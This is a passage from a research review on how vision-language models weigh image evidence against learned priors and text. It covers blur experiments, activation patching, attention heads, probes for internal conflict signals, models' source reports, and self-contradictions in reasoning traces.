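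The effects of blur and the prior add up. Blur lowers the log-odds by about the same amount whether the prior is weak or strong, and adding a term that let one effect depend on the other did not improve the predictions. Both weights were reliably above zero in ten of the eleven open models, but in Gemma-3 the prior weight was not. The evidence from commercial models is weaker. Their interfaces did not return usable scores for the priors, so the researchers used the average prior from the open models, and only GPT-6.1 Sol's prior weight was clearly positive.

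The equation predicts individual answers poorly. On held-out pictures, it explains only 3% to 10% of the deviance, a measure of prediction error. Its AUROC for predicting whether the model follows the image or its prior is 0.60 to 0.71, barely better than the 0.58 to 0.68 for the prior alone. Clarity and prior strength affect the outcome in consistent directions, but they leave most of the variation between pictures unexplained.

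Two of the failed tests concern the prior. In the first, the researchers added phrases to the sentences to strengthen or weaken a model's prior. In three LLaVA models the answers moved in the predicted direction, but 1.7 to 3.0 times as strongly as the equation implied. In the second, the researchers predicted that priors about colours would correlate at 0.3 or more with counts from two large public text collections, but the correlations were only 0.07 to 0.18. Word frequency in training text affected text conflicts in some models, but it seems to be a poor guide to visual priors. This test was rough, though, because the public collections are not the models' own training data.

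The blur also has to remain after resizing, because some models shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels, which removes most of a blur applied at full size. When Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the full-size pictures, three models with a small fixed input appeared to ignore clarity. Those models' clarity weights rose from roughly zero to between 0.31 and 0.33 when the researchers blurred the pictures after shrinking them.

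### The eagle matters more than the rest of the picture

LLaVA-NeXT answers the pirate question from the image, but graying out only the eagle makes its margin favour "parrot". In ten of the eleven models, editing the object that contradicts the model's expectation lowered the margin more than making the same edit to everything else in the picture. Blurring only that object lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91 logits, while graying out an area of the same size elsewhere lowered it by at most 0.13.

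The pirate picture is unusually fragile, however. In the nine models where the researchers counted reversals, graying the object reversed only 6% to 11% of the answers that had matched the image. Usually the model's preference for the image-based answer weakened, but the answer stayed the same.

Making the eagle easier to see did not reliably reduce prior override when the picture was already sharp. Sharpening the object or raising its contrast changed the image's win rate by between −4.5 and +0.8 percentage points, with no reliable gain on any of nine models. Cropping the picture to the object lowered the win rate in most models. Restoring the object helped only when the whole picture was badly blurred, raising the win rate by 10 to 35 points. Making a clear eagle clearer adds little, so prior override on a sharp picture must have another cause.

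The advantage of the contradicting object also disappeared when the model answered yes-or-no questions about ordinary photographs. Without a picture, the model's answers to such questions mostly reflect a tendency to say yes or no, and no particular object in the photograph contradicts that tendency.

### Weighing the sources or picking one

A model could produce all of these patterns either by using only the stronger source or by adding the two together. The difference matters for self-contradiction because, when the sources are added, the weaker one still affects how close the model came to giving the other answer.

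Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, compared the two possibilities directly, though for a different conflict. They gave four models an image and a text passage that supported different answers, such as a photograph of a blue sky and a description of a gray one. Their equation is

margin = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π₀

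where a positive margin favours the text. The model's margin with only the question is π₀. The term e_T is how far the passage shifts that margin when the model reads it without the image, and e_V is the shift from the image without the passage. An ideal reasoner that treated the two as independent evidence would simply add them, with both weights equal to 1. The "bias" is any departure from those weights.

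Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on examples with at most one source degraded, then predicted the margins for new examples with both degraded. The equation explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in Gemma3-4B. A rule that followed only the more confident source explained 45% to 61%. The weights also worked, without refitting, on pictures with blacked-out areas and passages with weaker support for their answer.

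Their results also explain how a model can favour images and still follow text. Qwen3.5-4B gave the passage only about two-thirds of the weight it gave the image. But on one set of real-world photographs, the passage's average evidence was 2.88 times as strong as the image's, because the passage stated the answer outright while the model had to interpret the image. After weighting, the passage contributed 1.94 times as much as the image. On scanned documents, the two contributions were nearly equal, at 0.95 to 1.

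Differences in method explain part of the contrast with the 3% to 10% that Vankadaru and DuTell could explain. They predicted which side won, while Barua and colleagues predicted the size of the margin, which is easier to predict with an additive equation. The two studies also measured the image's evidence differently. A blur setting indicates how degraded a picture is, but not how strongly it supports "eagle" in a particular model.

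That second problem is hard to avoid when an image conflicts with what the model learned in training. Researchers can show a model an image without a passage, but they cannot remove its training, so its answer to the image alone is already the outcome they want to predict. The case that models add evidence from both sources, rather than pick one source, is therefore strong when an image conflicts with a passage but only suggestive when it conflicts with a prior from training.

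### From the picture to the answer

Vankadaru and DuTell used activation patching to trace the eagle's evidence through a model. They ran the model on the original picture and on a grayscale copy, which lowers the margin. Then, in some layers, they replaced the original run's activations with the grayscale ones, either at the image's token positions or at the answer position, where the model predicts the next word. If this reproduced the drop in the margin, the evidence was at those positions in those layers.

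In LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers, patching the image positions at layer 13 reproduced 91% of the drop, and patching the answer position reproduced 3%. At layer 27 the figures were 7% and 88%. The two curves crossed between layers 20 and 21. Across all eleven models, the crossing fell between 53% and 74% of the way through the network. The curves have to cross because the evidence starts at the image positions and the model produces its answer from the last position, so the informative result is the depth of the crossing. But that depth shifted by up to 19% of the network's depth when the researchers used a different picture instead of a grayscale copy.

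These measurements help explain a puzzling result from the blue-banana experiments. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced the activations for a blue banana with those for a yellow one at a single layer. Doing this at every position flipped 60% to 84% of outputs from the image's answer to the prior's, but doing it only at the last position flipped 0% to 1%. They chose the layer where the logit lens first showed "blue" ahead of "yellow", which was around layer 13 on average in LLaVA-1.5. According to the grayscale experiment, almost none of the evidence from the image has reached the last position by then, so replacing the activations there should have very little effect.

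The comparison also casts some doubt on the logit lens. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues place the point where the image overtakes the prior 36% to 71% of the way through the model's layers. In the LLaVA models, this is well before most of the evidence reaches the answer position. One word's early lead over another may mean little when both still have low scores.

### Which source is the default

Once the evidence reaches the answer position, attention heads add it to the answer's score. Vankadaru and DuTell picked the 20 heads in each model that added most to the image's answer and replaced their outputs with averages. In seven of the eight architectures, this reversed 4% to 25% of the cases where the model had chosen the image's answer, compared with at most 6.5% for random heads from the same layers. Most cases did not change, so these heads account for only part of the image's influence.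 In Gemma-3, the method found no useful heads, but a different ranking did.

Strengthening the same heads was less useful as a remedy. Tripling their effect reversed 12% to 33% of the answers that had followed the prior. On a second set of pictures, however, 3% to 12% of the answers that had followed the image no longer did after the same change, and the method failed its planned test as a correction.

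*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* concludes that the image determines the answer by default, and that a few heads replace that answer with the prior's. Removing 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads in its five models flipped 68% to 96% of answers that had followed the prior, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers that had followed the image. The earlier results might suggest nearly the opposite, that the prior is the default and the model follows the image only if certain heads override the prior.

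The two studies asked different questions. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* showed models a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry *usually* is, so a model had to disregard the picture to give the correct answer, "red". The heads may therefore represent the instruction to disregard the picture as much as the knowledge that strawberries are red. When the researchers kept the question fixed and changed the picture, 1.8% to 40.6% of image-based answers flipped after they removed the heads they had found. That is still less than for prior-based answers, but the gap is much smaller in some models.

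The model's behaviour shows a default more clearly than its attention heads do. In the sentence-completion tests, the model answers from the image most of the time, and often does so even when the question asks for the prior. It is reasonable to call that tendency a default, but it doesn't follow that the model contains a default pathway and a separate override. When contributions to two answers are added together, removing those that support either answer favours the other, even without separate pathways.

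Researchers disagree more sharply about whether some heads work only when the image and the prior conflict. Ortu and colleagues identified 20 heads that favour the image and 20 that favour the prior in each of two models. In LLaVA-NeXT, reducing the first group's attention to the image and increasing the second group's attention to the text raised the share of answers that followed the prior from 27% to 74%. But suppressing the image-favouring heads' attention to the image did not change accuracy on a standard test of yes-or-no questions about which objects are present. They concluded that the heads work only when the image and the prior disagree.

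Vankadaru and DuTell selected heads by the same general method and found that these heads also matter when the picture agrees with the prior. Removing them lowered the margin by 0.42 to 1.58 logits in those cases, compared with 0.71 to 2.01 in conflicts. The evidence also reached the answer position at a similar depth in both cases, although only six of nine models met their strict criterion for "the same".

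Both findings can be right. If the picture and the prior both support "parrot", reducing its margin by one logit still leaves it ahead, so accuracy doesn't change even though the heads were contributing. Ortu and colleagues also used a different kind of question, which may depend on other heads. The margin is a more sensitive measure than accuracy, and the margin result favours the view that prior override uses the same mechanism a model ordinarily uses to read pictures.

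The studies agree that the important heads are mostly in the second half of the network and that, at least in the models they share, few heads have a large effect. It is less clear whether the same heads handle false sentences in text. Vankadaru and DuTell predicted that one circuit would handle both cases in three LLaVA models, but the overlap was too small to pass their test.

### The losing evidence remains inside the model

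A model might answer "yellow" because it never registered that the banana was blue. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested this by comparing the model's activations for the blue banana with those for an ordinary yellow one. If the model had failed to register the blue, the activations should be more alike when it answered "yellow". Across the ten models, the average difference when the model followed the image was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the difference when it followed its prior expectation. LLaVA-1.5-13B registered the altered colour more strongly when it failed to report it than when it reported it.

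Probes gave the same result. They detected the object's colour within the first tenth of the network, with an AUROC above 0.86, and their confidence was about the same whichever answer the model gave. Across individual cases, the strength of this signal predicted the answer with an AUROC of 0.528, which is close to guessing.

This evidence is limited, partly because image-based answers were so common that some models had only 22 to 39 failures to study. A probe may also detect something that varies with colour rather than colour itself. Patching gives some evidence that the model uses the information, since swapping in the yellow banana's activations at the image positions alone flipped 51% to 84% of outputs. But this was mostly in cases where the model had originally answered from the image, so it is weaker evidence about whether the visual evidence still has any influence when the model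 answers from its expectations.

This is compatible with the finding that models follow clearer images more often, because the bananas were all sharp, and Vankadaru and DuTell also found that further sharpening a clear picture doesn't help. Vision seems to limit the answer when the picture is poor, but when the picture is clear, the answer depends on how the model weighs the visual information it already has.

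Models' answers to direct questions also suggest that they keep the losing evidence. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a photograph of women playing soccer on a beach where men are playing volleyball. A model might complete "Some women are playing ___ on the beach" with "volleyball". The researchers collected such errors, then separately asked the models whether the right thing was in the picture, for example whether anyone was playing soccer. Depending on the model, 64% to 93% of the answers were correct.

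Those percentages probably overstate what the models registered, because the correct answer to these questions was always yes. The same models scored only 16% to 30% on questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether the women were playing volleyball. A general tendency to say yes would raise scores on the yes questions and lower them on the no questions.

### Reading the choice before the answer

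A model's intermediate activations often show whether it will follow the image or its expectations before it finishes computing its answer. Vankadaru and DuTell applied the logit lens, which needs no training, to the residual stream at the answer position partway through the network and compared the scores for "eagle" and "parrot". At layer 20 of 32, this comparison predicted the model's choice with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.83 in the three LLaVA models.

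The readout works best after the evidence from the image has arrived. Its AUROC three-quarters of the way through the network was 0.85 to 0.93 in models where the crossing came early and 0.57 to 0.81 in those where it came late. In most models it also predicted the answer much better than the strength of the prior did, so it measures more than the prior. Two models, Fuyu and LFM2-VL, showed no such gain at 62.5% of depth.

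On natural photographs, the AUROC was 0.88 to 0.98 after the researchers corrected for each model's general preference for yes or no. Part of that AUROC still reflects the model's default answer. More importantly for self-contradiction, the readout predicts which source the model will follow but does not detect whether the sources conflict. A picture of a pirate with a parrot, which matches expectations, would also produce a strong score for one answer.

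### A consistent answer can hide a conflict

In these experiments, the researchers deliberately created a conflict in every test item and scored a single short answer. An answer such as "parrot" or "eagle" cannot contradict itself, so the models produced no self-contradictions even though the sources conflicted every time. A consistent answer is therefore no evidence that the sources agreed.

Without the wolf picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. Ortu and colleagues report that with the picture, it gave "sun" 26% and "moon" 17%, a difference of about 0.4 in logits. Whichever word the software selects, the sentence reads smoothly and gives no sign that the other was a close alternative.

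Longer responses have more room for contradictions, but the absence of a contradiction would still be weak evidence that the image and the model's expectations agreed. Suppose that 30% of responses involve a conflict between the two, that 5% of those responses contradict themselves, and that responses without a conflict never do. About 29% of the consistent responses would still involve a conflict. These figures are invented, but consistency remains weak evidence of agreement whenever most conflicts end in a coherent answer.

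These studies give good evidence for the first of the hypothesis's three links, that two sources support different answers inside the model. They offer only a plausible mechanism for the second, that the conflict continues after the first answer. A model keeps the activations at the image positions while it writes and can use them again for each new word. After writing "parrot", it could therefore still pick up the eagle's white head or hooked beak when it describes the bird. But it can also copy "parrot" from the text it has already written, and none of these experiments measured the margin at a second mention.

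One of Vankadaru and DuTell's methods could help test the third link, that the surviving conflict causes the later, incompatible sentence. In the three LLaVA models, they removed 256 directions from the activations at the image positions. This reversed 34% to 42% of image wins but only 3% to 5% of prior wins, so it mainly weakened the image's influence. The method is imprecise, because those directions hold 71% to 98% of the variation in the activations, and the result did not hold in every architecture. They found no similar way to weaken the prior. At the answer position, the directions that carried the prior also carried the image's evidence, so removing one source there would damage the other.

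## Signs of conflict inside the model while it writes

Most of the experiments on prompts and images end with one short answer. A self-contradiction takes longer to write, so the second link of the hypothesis requires the conflict to last beyond the first statement. If it does, some sign of it should remain in the activations as the model continues writing. Researchers can look for that sign by running a probe at every token of the response. But after the first statement, the model may be writing about the conflict, and a probe can pick up that text as easily as any competition between sources.

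### Before the first word of the answer

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, looked for a conflict signal in Llama 3 8B just before it answered a question. The prompt contained a passage that either agreed with the model's memorised answer or contradicted it. They trained a probe on the residual stream at the last position of the prompt to tell the two cases apart. Its accuracy was at chance in the early layers and peaked at about 90% at layer 14 of 32. Another probe, trained only on prompts with a conflict, predicted whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory, and performed best at layer 16.

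Zhao and colleagues interpret the two-layer gap as the model detecting a conflict and then deciding between the sources. The peaks are weak evidence for this because the probes had different tasks and nobody intervened on the activations. A model that adds up support for two answers could produce both signals without any step that detects a conflict. The main test set also creates its contradictions by swapping a name in an otherwise unchanged passage, so the probe may partly respond to text that reads oddly. But the signal is probably not specific to one test set, since a similar probe in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), trained on edited facts, also worked on retrieved passages.

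Yang and colleagues looked for the same kind of signal when documents disagree. They wrote a consistent version of each set of conflicting documents and trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell the two versions apart. For most of their six types of disagreement, the AUROC rose above 0.85 in the middle and later layers. The probes detected changes over time and ambiguous names at earlier layers than misinformation and faulty inference. Since ambiguous names are not real contradictions, these probes respond to something broader than incompatible claims.

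The model often failed to resolve conflicts that a probe could detect. Changes over time were among the easiest conflicts to detect, yet Llama 3.1 8B answered only 19.5% of the questions involving them correctly. This may be partly due to a bias towards whichever document comes first. Yang and colleagues measured how much each document raised the likelihood of the model's summary, averaged over all combinations of the other documents. When names were ambiguous, the first document accounted for 69.0% of the total contribution, although there were about three documents per question. It accounted for 38.4% when documents differed in level of detail and 35.0% when they differed in perspective, where a typical set had four to six documents.

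Shuffling the documents did not remove the bias. At every layer, the activations for the full set leaned towards those for the first document alone. The researchers' steering method, which counteracts this lean, raised accuracy on changes over time to 38.7%. The experiment tested only documents in the prompt, but if models also favoured their own earlier sentences, a first statement would tend to prevail over later evidence and contradictions would be rarer.

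### Following a conflict through a reasoning trace

*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to track conflicts through long responses. It distinguishes two kinds of conflict. An *objective conflict* exists when two sources, in the input or the model's learned knowledge, disagree about a fact, whatever the model goes on to write. An *effective conflict* occurs when the model relies on incompatible information at a particular step in its response. An objective conflict may never become effective.

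They built inputs with one planted conflict each, of three types:

- **Image against prior:** 750 generated pictures that defy common sense, such as a boat sailing on desert sand.
- **Image against text:** about 1,000 photographs, each with an invented description that contradicts it.
- **Prior against text:** questions about common misconceptions, with a list of wrong answers in the prompt.

Three open reasoning models, R1-Onevision, Ocean-R1 and Llama-3.2V, wrote about 7,500 traces in response to the inputs. GPT-5 then divided each output into short claims, checked them against the image, the prompt or an established answer, and labelled each as supported or as one of the three types of conflict. Depending on the model, between 78% and 90% of the outputs contained at least one claim labelled as a conflict. The researchers designed the inputs to provoke conflicts, so these percentages don't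 measure how often conflicts occur in ordinary use.

Every token in a claim inherited the claim's label, and tokens outside any claim counted as free of conflict. The probe reads the activation vector h at token t and gives a probability to each of four classes z, namely no conflict and the three types:

P(z | hₜ) = softmax(W·hₜ + b)

Training adjusts W and b to minimise

L = −Σₜ wₜ · log P(zₜ | hₜ)

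where zₜ is the token's label. Only 4% to 7% of tokens carried a conflict label, so a probe could achieve a low error rate by always answering "no conflict". The weights wₜ prevent this by making a mistake on a conflict token count roughly 8 to 12 times as much.

The probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 across the four classes and three models. In the two 28-layer models, they did best between layers 15 and 22, and Tang and colleagues used layer 20. In Llama-3.2V, they used layer 39 of 40. They describe all of these layers as "mid-to-late" and list layer 39 as 78% of the model's depth, but it is 97.5%. Activations that close to the output largely determine the next word, so a probe there may be detecting the word the model is about to write. The outputs of attention heads on conflict tokens became weaker in the 28-layer models and stronger in Llama-3.2V, which doesn't suggest a shared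 mechanism.

### How good the probe is

The headline AUROC comes from the most favourable of three scoring methods, which uses the highest-scoring token in each claim. This method requires knowing where each claim begins and ends. GPT-5 marked those boundaries after the model had finished writing, so a monitor running during generation would not have them. The table shows the linear probe's range across the three models.

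| Scoring method | No conflict against the rest | One conflict type against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.82–0.89 | 0.86–0.97 |
| Only tokens inside claims | 0.77–0.80 | 0.83–0.98 |
| Highest-scoring token in each claim | 0.93–0.95 | 0.93–0.99 |

The results in the right-hand column make the probe look better than it is. Each type of conflict came from a different dataset with its own style of prompt, so a token in a discussion of a medical misconception could be an example of prior against text but almost never of image against prior. A probe could therefore name the type mostly by recognising the kind of task. This may be why Tang and colleagues could identify the conflict in the input by counting flagged tokens, with 100% accuracy for prior against text in two models. They planted only one conflict in each input, and inputs with several would be a harder test.

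Recognising the task helps much less with separating supported claims from conflicting ones. On tokens inside claims, the linear probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80. A larger, nonlinear probe reached 0.96 to 0.98, so the information seems to be present, but the gap weakens the paper's conclusion that conflict is encoded linearly. A larger probe can also more easily learn accidental features of the datasets.

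According to its confusion matrix, the probe correctly passed 88.7% of conflict-free tokens but missed 46.6% of conflict tokens. It missed 67.1% of image-against-prior tokens, the type most relevant to prior override. False alarms are also a problem because conflict tokens are rare. They averaged 4.2% to 7.4% of the text in the three models' outputs, so at these error rates only about 17% to 28% of flagged tokens would be conflict tokens. Some of the misses are excusable because the label covers every word of a claim, while only one or two words may express the conflict.

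### A conflict between sources or a sentence about one

A more basic problem is that Tang and colleagues define effective conflict as something happening inside the model, but GPT-5 had to label it from the text. Its instructions were to mark a claim as image against prior if it "contradicts the image due to reliance on learned priors". GPT-5 can check whether a claim contradicts the image, but it has to guess why. Human annotators reviewed a tenth of the labels and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they also judged causes from the text. The probe therefore learned to predict how a reader would classify the words, and a high score doesn't show that two sources were competing when the model wrote them.

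In one of three responses that the researchers present in detail, a picture shows blue apples and the model denies that any of the apples are blue. When the response lists blue among the fruits' colours early on, the probe treats the word as supported, but it later flags the words that call the apples red. This pattern could be a sign that the prior is overriding the image, but a detector of false statements would produce the same pattern.

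One sentence in the same trace contradicts itself by calling the bell pepper the only blue fruit and also describing it as yellow and orange, not blue. The blue in the picture may have still influenced the model after it had classified the apples as red. But the trace had already listed blue among the fruits' colours, so the model may only have been naming a fruit to match that earlier sentence. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to weaken the influence of the image and the earlier sentence separately, which they did not do.

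In another example, the prompt describes an electric bus with a small fire on board, but the photograph shows a horse-drawn tram. The model rejects the description point by point and describes the picture correctly. The probe still flags 19 tokens as conflicts between image and text, clustered around words such as "electric" and "fire", which the model repeats to refute the description. The signal appears here even though the model has resolved the conflict correctly and is discussing it openly.

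The last response comes closest to the pattern the hypothesis predicts. The prompt asks whether a heart attack is the same thing as a cardiac arrest and supplies five wrong answers, all of which say or imply that it is. In the trace, the model correctly defines the two as distinct events, works through the list, and chooses an option beginning with "Yes" because both supposedly involve inadequate blood flow to the heart. It never withdraws either position. The probe treats the definitions as supported and flags 39 tokens, and its signal rises sharply when the model starts to evaluate the wrong answers. Those answers were in the prompt from the beginning, but if they were competing with the model's knowledge while it wrote the definitions, the probe did not detect it.

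Comparing a probe with a classifier given only the text would help show how much the activations add. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) made this comparison for a probe that predicts whether an answer comes from the prompt or from memory. They deleted the answer from the passage when the model could answer from memory, and left it in otherwise. Text-only classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.65 to 0.67. The best probe reached 0.92 to 0.93 at the first word of the answer, so it was clearly using more than the wording of the passage. Tang and colleagues report no such comparison.

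This evidence shows only that the probe finds activations that accompany text expressing a conflict, or text that a reader would attribute to one. The probe may also detect competition between sources, but the experiment can't separate the two. Tang and colleagues also report no test on the words leading up to a claim. A signal there would be more persuasive because the conflicting text would not yet exist.

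### Acting on the signal

Tang and colleagues also tried to change what the models wrote, using three methods. Contrastive decoding computes each token's score with the real image and with a blank one, then boosts the tokens that the real image favours. They applied steering at layer 20 or 39. In probe-guided decoding, the model considers its five likeliest next tokens, and the software selects the one with the highest value of

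(1 − α) · log p + α · P(no conflict)

where p is the token's ordinary probability, P(no conflict) is the probe's estimate after that token, and α is 0.6.

With probe-guided decoding, the share of tokens flagged for conflict between image and text fell from 10% to about 2% in R1-Onevision and from 10% to 4% in Ocean-R1. In Llama-3.2V it stayed at 3%, whereas contrastive decoding raised it to 15%. The evidence for improvement is partly circular because the same probe guided the choice of words and flagged the conflicts.

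In a better check, a language model judged the finished text and found about 30% fewer obvious errors with probe-guided decoding. The probe's signal is therefore useful, but a detector of false statements would be useful in the same way. The researchers also found it much easier to push the models towards the reliable source than towards the unreliable one, and suggest that models have an internal preference for reliable sources. For probe-guided decoding, the labels offer a simpler explanation. A "conflict" label nearly always marks a departure from the truth, so avoiding flagged tokens can hardly push a model towards the false source. None of the measurements counted self-contradictions, so the third link of the hypothesis remains untested.

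### The same words with a different history

Researchers can separate a conflict from the text that expresses it by holding the text fixed and changing only the activations. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Context or Knowledge* to study how a model reports the source of its answer. Their method uses the key-value cache, which stores vectors for each token at every layer. Later tokens attend to earlier ones through these vectors.

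Suppose a model reads the document "The capital of France is Paris" and answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. When asked for its source, it cites the document. If the document is instead "Snow melted slowly on the hills", the model still answers "Paris" but cites its own knowledge. The question and answer contain the same words in both runs, but their cached vectors differ because the model processed them after different documents.

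Before asking about the source, the researchers copied the cached question and answer from one run into the other, leaving the words and the document's own cache unchanged. In all four models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, every report switched to match the run that supplied the cache. Deleting or replacing the document after the answer never changed a report, even though the models could quote a replacement document when asked. The models were therefore not simply rereading the document to work out where the answer came from.

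This is some of the clearest evidence that information about sources persists after the first answer and affects later text. But a transformer computes essentially the same cache for a given text whether it wrote the text or only read it, so the cache can't record the act of choosing a source. It may record only that a relevant document was available, though Afendulev and colleagues leave this question open. Availability and use are particularly hard to separate for the true document about France, because the model would have answered Paris anyway.

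A further experiment connects the cached information to the choice of source. The researchers averaged the difference in cached values between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one. In the two smaller models, adding or subtracting three times this difference after the answer changed 98.9% to 100% of the reports. Random changes of the same size altered at most 1.1%.

Applying it at twice its normal size while the models read the question and answered also changed their answers. This switched 71% of OLMo-3-7B's answers and 51% of Qwen3-8B's from the document to memory, and 85% and 73% from memory to the document, each time against the prompt's instructions. Random changes switched at most 4% of answers, except that they moved 24% of OLMo's from memory to the document. The report and the choice of source therefore seem to share part of their basis.

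After a false document leads a model to answer Tokyo instead of Paris, the cache contains enough information for the model to name the document as its source. The experiment does not show whether Paris keeps enough support to reappear in a later sentence, which would make the response contradict itself.

### Asking the model which source it used

If models could report their sources accurately, a researcher could ask the model where each half of a contradiction came from. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the report matched the expected source, so the near-perfect rates in the cache experiment don't show that models can report their sources accurately.

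In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) had models end each answer by naming any information they had relied on. To test the accuracy of these reports, they gave the models questions with a suggested answer from the user, then asked the same questions four times without the suggestion. A suggestion counted as influential if the model adopted it and gave the same answer at most once in the four repeats. It counted as not influential if the model rejected it, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the repeats.

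Eleven frontier models had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.66 in crediting the suggestions that influenced them, where guessing scores 0.50. Balanced accuracy averages the share of influential suggestions that a model credits and the share of other suggestions that it leaves out. Nine of the models credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but also 65% of those that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of the others.

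Zhou and colleagues improved these reports with training. When they trained a model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning trace, balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the trace but only 0.50 in the final answer. Training the final statement directly on the results of the removal test raised balanced accuracy to between 0.85 and 0.90 in four open models. One of these models, examined more closely, was still wrong in about one response in six, mostly because it confused agreeing with a suggestion with depending on it. The researchers do not claim that the trained models introspect. A model could do well by learning which questions it tends to get right by itself.

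The timing of the question may also matter. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six Gemma and Llama models, whose source reports were almost perfect when a single trial was involved. After a delay, the models did better on items that came from outside than on items they had generated. Their answers may therefore be less reliable when they are asked about sentences they wrote much earlier in a long response.

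Removing a source is a better test than asking about it. To remove one partway through a response, a researcher would have to delete the source's cached vectors and recompute the cache for everything written since the source appeared, including the first statement. Otherwise the vectors for the first statement may still carry the source's influence, as they did when Afendulev and colleagues deleted documents after the answer.

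## Incompatible descriptions of one image in the same reasoning trace

Researchers planted almost all the conflicts described so far. *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies contradictions that models write unprompted. In one trace, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking correctly writes that a beach sign points left. It later writes that all the signs point right and bases its answer on this second statement, without withdrawing either one.

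### Finding the contradictions

Four open reasoning models (Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B, Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V) each answered 27,737 questions about images. The questions came from four public benchmarks (CV-Bench, BLINK, NaturalBench and TallyQA), which test skills such as counting, judging spatial relations and noticing small visual details.

Ma and colleagues call each place where a trace records what is in the picture a *look*, and each statement recorded there a *visual clue*. Two clues conflict if they are incompatible descriptions of the same attribute of the same object and the trace presents both as true of the picture. This is essentially the definition of self-contradiction, applied to the reasoning trace instead of the final response. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, read the traces without the images to look for conflicts.

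It found at least one conflict in 42% of traces, ranging from 37.8% to 45.7% across models and from 31.9% to 53.5% across benchmarks. Explicit revisions appeared in only 9%, so the models left incompatible statements uncorrected much more often than they marked one as wrong. Another 21% of traces contained hypothetical statements. Neither revisions nor hypothetical statements counted as conflicts.

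Wang and colleagues found contradictions in 2.74% of final responses. The two studies used different models and questions, but the kind of text probably explains part of the gap. The traces averaged well over 1,000 tokens and described the same objects repeatedly, while a final response may state only one of the competing descriptions. A reader who sees only the final response would miss many of these contradictions.

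Two human annotators checked 800 of the traces and agreed with Claude's judgement on 791 and 788. After a third annotator settled the differences, 334 of the 800 contained a conflict, which is again 42%. However, the annotators could see Claude's judgement while they checked it, so they may have accepted mistakes they would not have made independently. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this.

### Later looks are no more accurate

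Later looks at the image repeated an earlier clue in 91% of traces and added new information in only 20%.

Human annotators also compared all 623,518 clues with the images. Harder questions tend to produce more looks, so Ma and colleagues compared early and late looks only within groups of traces that had the same number of looks. In the four largest groups (four, six, seven and eight looks), the accuracy of clues about the attribute in question stayed within one percentage point from the first look to the last. Between one look and the next, 4.2% of these clues changed from correct to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to correct.

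Such small rates can still produce many contradictory traces. If 8.2% of steps change the clue and the steps are independent, a trace with seven looks, and therefore six steps between them, has a 40% chance of at least one change (1 − 0.918⁶).

Clues change from wrong to correct about as often as from correct to wrong. More would change to correct if models usually started from their priors and then corrected themselves from the image, and more would change to wrong if priors gradually displaced the image as the trace grew longer. Both effects could be present and cancel out, but random variation between two closely matched answers would produce the same balance.

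### The answer usually follows the last clue

In 74% of the traces with a conflict, one clue supported the correct answer and another a wrong one. When the correct clue came first, the final answer matched the later, wrong clue in 68.9% of cases and the correct one in 24.6%. When the wrong clue came first, the answer matched the later, correct clue in 81.4% of cases. This doesn't prove that order affects the answer, because a model that already leans towards an answer may write the clue supporting it last.

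To separate the effect of order from that of content, Ma and colleagues copied one correct and one wrong clue from each trace, added them to the end of the full trace in both orders, and let the model continue to an answer. In two control conditions, they replaced the second clue with a neutral one, a true statement about an unrelated part of the picture. The model had written all of these sentences. In some runs, they also added a hint that the clues conflicted.

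| Sentences added to the end of the trace | Accuracy | Accuracy with hint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct clue, then wrong clue | 20.9% | 66.6% |
| Wrong clue, then correct clue | 82.8% | 81.8% |
| Correct clue, then neutral clue | 89.4% | not tested |
| Wrong clue, then neutral clue | 13.9% | not tested |

Swapping the order of the same two sentences changed accuracy by 62 percentage points. Rewording the clues made almost no difference (21.7% and 82.6%), so the effect doesn't depend on exact repetition. The neutral clues rule out the explanation that the model can use a clue only if it is the last sentence, because an earlier clue usually determined the answer when the next sentence didn't contradict it.

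### Overriding the earlier clue or outweighing it

Ma and colleagues conclude that the later clue overrides the earlier one, but their figures fit at least as well with the weaker claim that both clues affect the answer and the later one affects it more. Accuracy was 82.8% when a wrong clue came before the correct one, and 89.4% when the correct clue came first and a neutral one followed. If the later correct clue completely cancelled the wrong one, the first figure should be at least as high as the second, so the earlier wrong clue probably still had some influence.

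A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that each clue shifts the log-odds of a correct answer by a fixed amount, upwards if it is correct and downwards if it is wrong. Let f be the size of the shift for a clue in the earlier position, l the size for one in the last position, and c a constant. The two neutral conditions give

c + f = 2.13 and c − f = −1.82

so f is about 1.98 and c about 0.15. The condition with the correct clue last gives c − f + l = 1.57, so l is about 3.40. A clue in the last position therefore has about 1.7 times the effect of one just before it. These values predict an accuracy of 22% when the wrong clue comes last, close to the observed 20.9%.

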